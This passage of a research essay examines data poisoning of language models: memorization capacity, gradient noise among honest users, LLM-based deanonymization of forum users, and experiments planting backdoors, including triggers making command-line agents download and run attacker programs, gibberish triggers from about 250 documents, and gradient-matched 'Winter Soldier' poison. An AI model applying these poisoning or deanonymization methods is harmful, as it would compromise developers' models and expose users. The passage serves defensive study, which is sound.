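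The proofs assume that the kinds are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language, where knowing many boilers certainly helps with a new one. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

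The need to memorize also shrinks as the dataset grows. If all kinds are equally common and there are as many examples as kinds, about 37% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With twice as many examples the share falls to 14%, and with ten times as many it is almost zero. A larger crawl would therefore remove this need if the number of kinds stayed fixed, but more web pages also bring more local businesses, private individuals and obscure products, each with few mentions.

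### How much a language model can store

The image classifiers that inspired Feldman's theory fitted nearly all of their training data. Large language models cannot do this, so the claim that the best models fit their training data completely does not apply to them. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Developers often train on most of their text only about once, and no model could predict every next word correctly because people continue the same sentence in different ways.

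Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalize from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model's probabilities can be used to compress a string, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorized. As they added strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

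The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in small models that learned random labels, and treats its measurements as amounts achieved, not upper limits. In both studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Averaged over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store all the text. But the model doesn't have to use its capacity evenly. Identifying one address among 100 million takes about 27 bits, so the model could store about a billion addresses if it stored nothing else. It therefore can't memorize all its training data, but it has ample room for Weber's address.

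Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then relied increasingly on patterns shared between passages. When the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The researchers' formula also predicts that a simple membership test would do no better than guessing on an average passage from a modern training set. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, and their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. Results for average passages also provide little evidence about the unusual ones that matter most for privacy.

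Feldman's argument holds even if the model does not fit its training data perfectly, because it requires only that the model retain some rare answers that it cannot infer from other data.

### Whether accuracy needs more parameters

The survey's statements about size are best read as a record of what researchers believed in 2023. The survey acknowledges that its synapse estimate is an oversimplification, and the estimate also treats a parameter as if it were one bit. The survey makes an exception for image classification, where larger models did not seem to be much more accurate.

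Since then, better methods have brought large gains. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that such algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for research.

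Kaplan compared several models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text before post-training, with their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Post-training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can therefore add much capability without any improvement in pretraining.

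*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The loss trend does not show how much of the acceleration came from more parameters.

None of this proves that leading models are small. IT之家 also reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters could train on 15 trillion tokens within that limit. Developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't easily determine how large these models are.

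The answer probably also depends on the task. Better methods can teach a model of a given size to reason or write code more accurately, but the model cannot work out a village shop's opening hours from general principles. The capacity measurements suggest that a model needs more parameters to store more unrelated facts like these. A chatbot can look them up online instead, but it may find a page planted by an attacker.

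### Why learning from few examples helps a poisoner

A model that answers questions about rare things without looking them up must store facts that appeared only a few times in its training data. This is true whether or not the model fits the rest of that data, and whether it has ten billion parameters or ten trillion.

A poisoner can exploit the same ability. If 500 pages correctly describe a famous water filter, one false comment about it has little effect, and Feldman notes that memorizing a wrong answer can even be harmful when many other examples give the right one. But few people write about the Brightwell filter, so the planted claim may be most of the available evidence. In Feldman's theory, an algorithm has to memorize even a mislabelled singleton (the only example of its kind) if the observed label is the most likely one given the rest of the data. An algorithm that did not learn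 from isolated claims would ignore the Brightwell comment, but it would also ignore an honest plumber's only post about a rare boiler.

A large language model often needs more than one mention to learn a fact, but an attacker can post the same claim many times under different names. If nobody else discusses the subject, these posts would look like agreement among several independent sources.

More parameters may also help the attacker directly. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest learning methods, with H honest and P poisoned examples. Hoang, who also co-wrote the survey, proved that once the number of parameters reaches about 169·(H/P)², an attacker can almost always choose poisoned examples that make training stop at any model the attacker wants. This holds even with two standard defences that limit the influence of each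 gradient. With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

In a model with very many parameters, the gradient of a random honest example is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move, so each honest example helps only a little. An attacker can make all the poisoned gradients point the same way, which gives each one roughly √D times as much effect as an honest one in a model with D parameters. In experiments on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, Hoang found that models under attack could benefit from using fewer parameters, even though this limits what they can express.

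The proof assumes honest data spread evenly in all directions and an attacker who can choose every feature of the poisoned examples. Real text is far from evenly spread, and an attacker posting on a forum has to write text that looks like a comment. Hoang discusses neural networks only informally, so the theorem does not establish how much a large language model's size helps an attacker.

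## Differences between honest users

The third premise is that honest users differ so much that a poisoner can hide among them and an attacker can tell them apart. El-Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difference. Fundamental heterogeneity means users would complete the same sentence differently no matter how much text they supplied. Empirical heterogeneity means each user supplies too little text to show what they typically write, so two people with identical habits can look different.

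Their example of the first kind is the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is". Some people would finish it with Roger Federer, others with Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal. Suppose the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a very simple model has one parameter per player, a score that it converts into a probability. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the shares. Even then, each group's data would change the three scores in a different direction:

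| User's answer | Federer score | Williams score | Nadal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer (50%) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Williams (30%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Nadal (20%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

The changes in each column, weighted by the shares, add up to zero, so training stops there. But the users' gradients still differ, and more data from each user would only make the estimates of those differences more precise.

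Language models can pick up differences between individual writers. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small language models from scratch, each on the books of a different author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Authors with whole books to compare are probably easier to tell apart than forum users with a few comments each.

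### How little one user's data shows

For empirical heterogeneity, the survey gives a formula. Call the average gradient over everything a user might write the user's true gradient. Suppose that each data point gives this true gradient plus random noise, with standard deviation σ in each of the d parameters. Averaging m independent data points reduces the variance in each parameter to σ²/m. The squared distance from the true gradient is the sum of the squared errors in all d parameters, or about dσ²/m, so the typical distance is

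σ√(d/m).

With 8 billion parameters and 50 data points, the distance is about 12,600σ. This should be judged relative to the true gradient's length, because the true gradient also has 8 billion entries and may be long too.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison possible by measuring the gradient noise scale, B, which is the total variance of the noise divided by the squared length of the true gradient G. In the survey's notation, B = dσ²/‖G‖², so the distance is √(B/m) times the length of the true gradient. The paper estimates B by comparing gradients from small batches with the average over eight such batches, since averaging shrinks the noise but leaves the true gradient unchanged. It covers 178 training runs on web text, with models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In well-tuned runs, B ended up between half a million and a million tokens.

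The table uses B = 1 million and assumes that a user who writes 300 words a day produces about 400 tokens.

| One user's text | Tokens | Distance from true gradient, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|
| A 37-word comment | 50 | 141 |
| One year of writing | 146,000 | 2.6 |
| Ten years of writing | 1.46 million | 0.8 |

The gradient from a single comment is therefore almost entirely noise, and the gradients of two honest commenters are nearly perpendicular. These figures are rough. Aach and colleagues measured B on text from many writers, so it includes differences between people as well as the noise in one person's text. On the other hand, the words in one comment are related, so they carry less information than independent words would.

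The measurements support the survey's claim that users supply too little data, but not its explanation that this is because d is so large. At the same training loss, B was roughly the same for all model sizes. Larger models had a higher B mainly because they reached a lower loss. This may not hold far beyond a billion parameters, or for models whose developers scale the training settings differently.

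### Rare words and extreme gradients

The formula also assumes that the noise has a moderate, finite variance. In heavy-tailed data, rare cases are so extreme that the variance may be infinite, or too large to measure with any practical sample. The survey's evidence for heavy tails is *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019). The paper measured how far gradients for BERT, an early language model, were from their average when computed on many small batches of text. Some were much further away than most, and the estimated variance had still not settled as the sample approached 10 million. For an image classifier, it settled quickly. BERT's noise became less extreme during training, so the first measurements, taken before training, exaggerate the problem.

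Word frequencies help to explain these tails. According to *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as in Feldman's example. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed it exactly, the 100 most common would make up about 46% of all text. The 40,000 rarest would make up 14%, though each would hardly ever appear. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also traces heavy-tailed gradients to word frequencies, and a heavy-tailed noise model fitted its experiments with GPT-2. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports heavy-tailed errors during fine-tuning of a newer model, Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

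Extra data helps less when the noise has heavy tails. If the noise has finite moments only up to order p, where p is between 1 and 2, the standard guarantee is that the error of an average over m samples shrinks in proportion to m^(1/p − 1). For p = 2 this is the usual 1/√m, so 100 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 10. For p = 1.5 the guaranteed factor is only about 4.6. In *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026) found results consistent with p = 1.5 for a language model with 70 million parameters. The evidence is indirect because they inferred this from which training methods worked best.

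All these measurements used batches of mixed text, so they don't show how much individual users differ. Researchers also disagree about how much heavy tails matter. Zhang and colleagues thought the tails were a main reason Adam, a widely used training method, works better than plain gradient descent on language. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor*, found that Adam's advantage grew when larger batches reduced the noise, which counts against that explanation but doesn't show that the tails are absent.

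### A rare dialect among a thousand users

Suppose a home-repair forum has 1,000 users who have all posted enough to reveal how they usually write. Of these, 980 write in standard English and 15 honest users write in a rare regional dialect. An attacker runs the other five accounts and uses them to praise the Brightwell filter while imitating the dialect.

Discarding the 2% of users whose gradients are furthest from the average may remove all 20 dialect accounts. This would stop the attack, but the model would also learn nothing from the 15 honest speakers. If the developer keeps all the accounts, the attacker controls 0.5% of the total but 25% of those that write in the dialect. The model could then learn to recommend Brightwell mainly to people who write in the dialect, and a developer who tests only in standard English would not notice.

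Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) show in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that poison can have such a selective effect. They fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions, plus some prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. When 1% of the examples were poisoned, the smaller model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The prompts contained no unusual trigger word for a filter to catch, although a toxicity detector might have caught the answers.

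The dialect also makes its honest speakers easier to find. Someone who knows that a neighbour speaks it can narrow the search from 1,000 accounts to 20. If they also know which model of boiler the neighbour owns, and one user in 20 has mentioned that model, the two clues together leave about one account.

### Identifying people by what they write

Researchers have long identified authors by their style, and language models can now do this without special training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a test in which a model correctly picked who wrote a film review or blog post from ten candidates about 85% of the time. Another method correctly identified who wrote a piece of computer code about two-thirds of the time, from among hundreds of programmers.

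These tests supply the list of candidate authors, which is often the hardest thing to get. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that combines features such as sentence length and punctuation with a language model's judgment. They tested whether it could put the journalist who wrote each of 1,000 news articles on a shortlist of 20. It succeeded 78.1% of the time with a prepared database of journalists' writing, but 1.2% of the time with only web search and the model's own knowledge.

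What people write about can reveal more than their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and tried to find each person among about 89,000 forum users. Their method has four steps:

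1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A numerical comparison of the summaries finds the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model picks one of the 100, or none.
4. A third model checks the choice and states how confident it is.

With a confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. The numerical comparison alone found 4.4%. An older method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

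Lermen and colleagues also split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts, a year apart, and tried to match the parts among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the users, again with 99% of the answers right. In a harder test that used only people's opinions of films in different Reddit forums, they matched 2.8%. Success depended strongly on the amount of text. With 90% of the answers right, the method matched 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

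These rates may overestimate how well the attacks work on people who try to stay anonymous. Users who publicly link their accounts may be careless about other details, and two parts of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Like attribute inference, the attacks don't require a model trained on the posts. They show that users are recognisable, as the third premise requires, but not that a trained model would reveal who they are.

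When honest users write more text, their gradients become less noisy, which makes it harder for a poisoner to hide among them, but the users themselves become easier to identify.

### When all honest users are alike

El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that training can resist poisoning if honest users do not differ. Several research groups have proved this when honest users are in the majority and each has plentiful data from the same distribution. Suppose 60 honest users all submit the gradient (3, 1) and 40 attackers submit whatever they like. The median of each coordinate still gives (3, 1), because more than half of the users submitted those values. If there were 60 attackers and 40 honest users instead, the attackers could all submit (−3, −1), and no one could tell from the data which group was honest.

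Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure the robustness of an averaging method by dividing its squared error by the spread of the honest vectors. They exclude the case where all honest vectors are equal because it is of little interest: any reasonable method would return the majority's shared value. When honest vectors differ, the fifth premise applies and no method can guarantee zero error.

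The "plentiful data" condition is hard to meet. For a user's measured gradient to be within 10% of the true one, √(B/m) must be at most 0.1. If B is 1 million tokens, the user must write at least m = 100 million tokens, which would take nearly 700 years at 300 words a day. So the proofs for identical users do not cover ordinary people, even those who agree about everything.

The survey also argues informally that training on identical users protects privacy, because removing one of them would hardly change the best parameters. This argument also requires plentiful data, since two people with the same writing habits may still mention different home addresses.

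### Where users really disagree

Much of what people write is uncontroversial. Nearly everybody would complete "the capital of France is" the same way, and grammar often leaves little choice about the next word. Stropkay and colleagues averaged over long texts, so their result doesn't show whether authors differ in most sentences or only in some. Lermen and colleagues had a model discard generic comments before they compared Reddit histories, which suggests that the revealing details are concentrated in part of what people write.

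People can also write about different things without disagreeing. One user's posts about boilers and another's about tennis produce different gradients early in training, but one model can learn both subjects. If all users would continue any given context in the same way, a flexible enough model could fit everyone with one set of parameters. Each user's true gradient would then be zero, so the fundamental differences between their gradients would disappear by the end of training. With such a model, these differences would remain only where users' completions of the same context conflict, as in the tennis example.

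More context can settle some of those conflicts. "I have supported Federer since 2003, and the greatest of all time tennis player is" has a much more predictable ending than the original sentence. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the lowest possible average loss on the original sentence is about 1.03, but the loss could fall almost to zero if the context always revealed the writer's favourite. The same parameters can represent all three opinions, although El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the disagreement as one about which parameters a model should learn.

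This weakens the third premise, but the danger remains. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best water filter may give no clue about their preferences, so the developer still has to decide whose opinion it should give. A false claim about the little-known Brightwell filter can also succeed even when honest users don't disagree.

A model's ability to use context also helps attackers. In the forum example, honest users are 99.5% of all users but only 75% of those who write in the dialect, and the 75% matters more if the model treats the dialect as a separate context. In a narrower context, such as one dialect and one brand of boiler, the attacker's five accounts could be the majority. Narrow contexts also endanger privacy, because a context that fits only one person lets the model learn what that person would write.

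## How much poisoned data an attack needs

How much poisoned data an attack needs depends largely on how much honest text deals with the same thing. A backdoor relies on a trigger that hardly anyone except the attacker writes, which is an even narrower context than one dialect and one brand of boiler.

### Aims and stages of an attack

Attackers who want to cause general damage have to counteract all the honest data, while those who want to plant a belief, such as the Brightwell claim, have to counteract only what honest people write on that subject. A backdoor's trigger may make the model output nonsense, answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, or issue a malicious command on the user's computer.

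Attackers can also choose which stage of training to poison. Anyone who can post on the web can try to poison pretraining. To poison fine-tuning, an attacker has to supply sample answers, perhaps as a contractor. Attackers can also poison human feedback. Developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. A contributor who always prefers harmful answers when a prompt contains the trigger can teach the reward model to score them highly, and the main model then learns the backdoor from the scores. Rando and Tramèr demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2023.

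Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that attackers with access to post-training data can mount stronger attacks. But developers often check that data by hand, which they cannot do with trillions of words from the web.

### Why a rare trigger needs few examples

Suppose k poisoned documents and c honest ones continue the same phrase in different ways. The loss is lowest when the model gives the attacker's continuation the probability k / (k + c).

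Suppose one web page in a million compares two well-known boiler makers. A corpus of 100 million pages then has about 100 genuine comparisons, and a corpus of 10 billion has about 10,000. An attacker who wants as many poisoned pages as genuine ones needs about 100 in the first corpus and 10,000 in the second, which is the same percentage of each.

If honest people never write the trigger, c is zero in both corpora, and no honest page shows the trigger followed by something other than the attacker's text. The model still needs enough examples of the trigger to learn what follows it, but there is no obvious reason for that number to grow with the corpus. Clean text can weaken the association only indirectly, when training on it changes the same parameters.

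### The older assumption of a fixed percentage

Researchers used to measure the poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of it. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, planted one of four behaviours in each model, and then gave the models ordinary post-training on unpoisoned data.

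Three of the four behaviours survived. One trigger made models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Another made the larger models repeat their confidential instructions more fully than clean models did under a hand-written attack. Planted preferences for a product or a false fact also survived, and these needed no trigger. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. Its trigger often made the models ramble, but a safety classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers.

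Gibberish needed the least poison. It survived post-training at a rate of 0.001%, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%.

In Olmo 3's final mix, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or nearly 120 million comments as short as those Graf and colleagues planted. Zhang and colleagues considered 0.1% feasible because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of an earlier OLMo corpus. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia with well-timed edits, which would poison nearly 0.3% of that corpus. But Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, so the same edits would poison at most 0.0026% of it.

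The experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered, because every model trained on the same amount of text and the two always changed together.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data by varying the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They ran each of the resulting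 24 setups three times, producing 72 models.

Souly and colleagues again tried to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a language model gives to a typical token. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

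The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The attack worked equally well on both, although the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier results are consistent with such a threshold. The lowest poisoning rate that clearly worked in their experiments, 0.001%, amounted to a million poisoned tokens, and the next rate down amounted to 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the threshold was between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000.

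To test another behaviour, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suggest this is because a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches provides fewer updates.

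Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation based on a single artificial neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the training examples in one class and changes their labels. If the neuron has only the linear part, w·x + c, the attack works once πα² is large enough, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If training can also turn the direction u towards the trigger, the squared part becomes a trigger detector. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the same reduction in poisoned examples requires a trigger only 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes.

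This helps explain why networks that learn their own features are easy to backdoor, but the formula still depends on the percentage of poisoned data. Under the formula, a 22-fold drop in that percentage requires a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, whereas the same trigger worked at every size in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so it cannot show how many poisoned examples are enough.

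It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, about 420,000 in total, while a planted comment has only about 50. The estimate of 6,300 posts, based on Graf and colleagues' survival rates, assumes that 250 comments are enough. If the attack needed 420,000 tokens, 8,400 comments would have to survive, and the attacker would have to post about 212,000.

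### Fine-tuning, and how backdoors fade

Souly and colleagues repeated the test in fine-tuning, with a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. When they taught that model to switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

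The formulas they fitted to these results predict that an attacker would need only about three to five more poisoned examples if the dataset were a hundred times larger. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, mattered much more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of examples required from 90 to 20.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the number of examples mattered and their share of the training data did not. But its backdoor, which made a model that operates software take a hidden action, never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

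Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 clean training steps, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Poison that a model sees only early in training may therefore have little effect by the end.

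Training aimed at the planted behaviour removed it faster. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. However, the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, and a developer who did not know about a backdoor could not choose examples so well.

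### Backdoors in agents that run commands

None of the 72 models went through post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Souly and colleagues as having shown that such backdoors survive post-training, but the only relevant test in Souly and colleagues' work, the one with German questions, suggests the opposite. Hu and colleagues' own experiment provides better evidence.

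Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Three stages of clean post-training then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing commands for a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type without the attacker's help. The agent had 32 tries at each test request, and the researchers counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

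| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 tries | Ordinary text, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of poison, so extra poison cannot explain the rise. But results varied so much between runs that the attack worked better on the most vulnerable 0.6-billion-parameter model than on the least vulnerable 1.7-billion-parameter one.

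Trying each request 32 times makes a weak backdoor look stronger. The command appeared at least once for 10.5% of requests. If every try had the same 1.8% chance of success, that figure would have been about 44%, so some requests must have been much more likely than others to trigger the backdoor.

The poisoning did not show up in ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they were about as good as a clean model at command-line tasks. Without a trigger, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries.

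Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the requests rather than the trigger, because Hu and colleagues used different requests for each trigger. The company's name appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural answer. For the rare string, they excluded requests to download or install anything. They did not report a control test of the poisoned models on the same set-up requests with a harmless path.

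Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations. With the ordinary-text trigger at 4 billion parameters, the imitation conversations had a success rate of only 3.2% in 32 tries. Prose is also harder to filter out, because it has no conversation format that a filter could recognise.

In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison for the rare string. At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the agent produced the command for 20.0% of requests in 32 tries. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so for 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably planted gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. An amount of poison that is enough for one behaviour may therefore be far too small for another, especially one that has to survive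 post-training.

### Planted preferences and model size

Graf and colleagues tested planted preferences and found the opposite trend with model size. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small share of comments favouring one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They compared the models' probability for an unseen answer praising the favoured brand with their probability for the same answer with the brand names swapped.

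At a poison rate of 0.1%, poisoned models of every size preferred the favoured brand about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on sample answers to users' requests), about 40% of this effect remained at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained at 709 million and above. When the planted comments did not label their questions and answers, no effect remained after tuning at 1.3 billion parameters.

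The larger models lost more of the preference even though they had trained on more poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so when the same percentage of the data was poisoned, the largest model trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The published figures therefore also allow comparisons between models that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens at different percentages. The table gives the increase in preference before instruction tuning.

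| Poisoned tokens | Higher percentage, smaller model | Lower percentage, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 0.01%, 65 million parameters: 9.5 points | 0.001%, 709 million: 11.1 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 0.01%, 150 million: 16.0 points | 0.001%, 1.3 billion: 11.2 points |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 0.1%, 65 million: 18.6 points | 0.01%, 709 million: 17.6 points |
| 5 to 6 million | 0.1%, 150 million: 20.1 points | 0.01%, 1.3 billion: 18.7 points |

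Except in the second row, a tenfold difference in percentage mattered little when the number of poisoned tokens was similar. Under the formula k / (k + c), the percentage should have mattered, because honest people write about Boeing and Airbus too. Perhaps few web pages answer such direct comparisons, so the models still saw little text that contradicted the planted comments. The test also used the same question-and-answer format as the poison, and that format may have acted partly as a trigger.

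### Why the results on size differ

Post-training may explain part of the disagreement. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer everyday questions, including ones much like "Boeing or Airbus?", and a larger model may learn more from the same data. Instruction-tuning data rarely includes anything like a backdoor's trigger, so the tuning is less likely to correct the planted response. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters, though they used different post-training data.

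The studies also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if one try in 32 produced the command, which suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Graf and colleagues measured an average preference between two answers, which had shifted by 2.6 points in their largest model after instruction tuning. That number is larger than the 1.8% success rate per try for the rare string at 4 billion parameters, but a small shift in brand preference matters little to any one user, while a single malicious command can be disastrous.

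The poison was also much more varied in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which used up to half a million different documents, than in Graf and colleagues', which used 40 short texts for each brand pair. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' smallest model saw each text roughly 1,300 times and their largest about 26,000 times. This repetition might teach a large model the exact wording more than a general preference. But variety alone is not enough, since Hu and colleagues' imitation conversations also covered thousands of topics and mostly failed.

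The model sizes in the two experiments overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and nobody has varied the aim, the trigger and the variety of the poison one at a time. The results so far do not support a general rule that larger models are easier or harder to poison.

### Poison without the planted text

In the backdoor experiments above, someone who searched the training data for the trigger would find the planted behaviour beside it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) describes how a model can learn a secret reply to a secret prompt when neither is in its training data.

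Training on the secret prompt and reply would move the model's parameters in a direction set by their gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for other passages whose gradients point in nearly the same direction by maximising cos(g_secret, g_poison), which equals 1 when the two directions are identical. Training on these passages has an effect similar to training on the secret.

They tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret reply were among its most likely next tokens. A random token would be in the top 20 only about once in 2,500 cases, so even a few hits are strong evidence. For the largest model, the probability of the result occurring by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Larger models seemed more sensitive to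 the poison, although the largest one also trained on twice as much text as the others. Benchmark scores did not change significantly.

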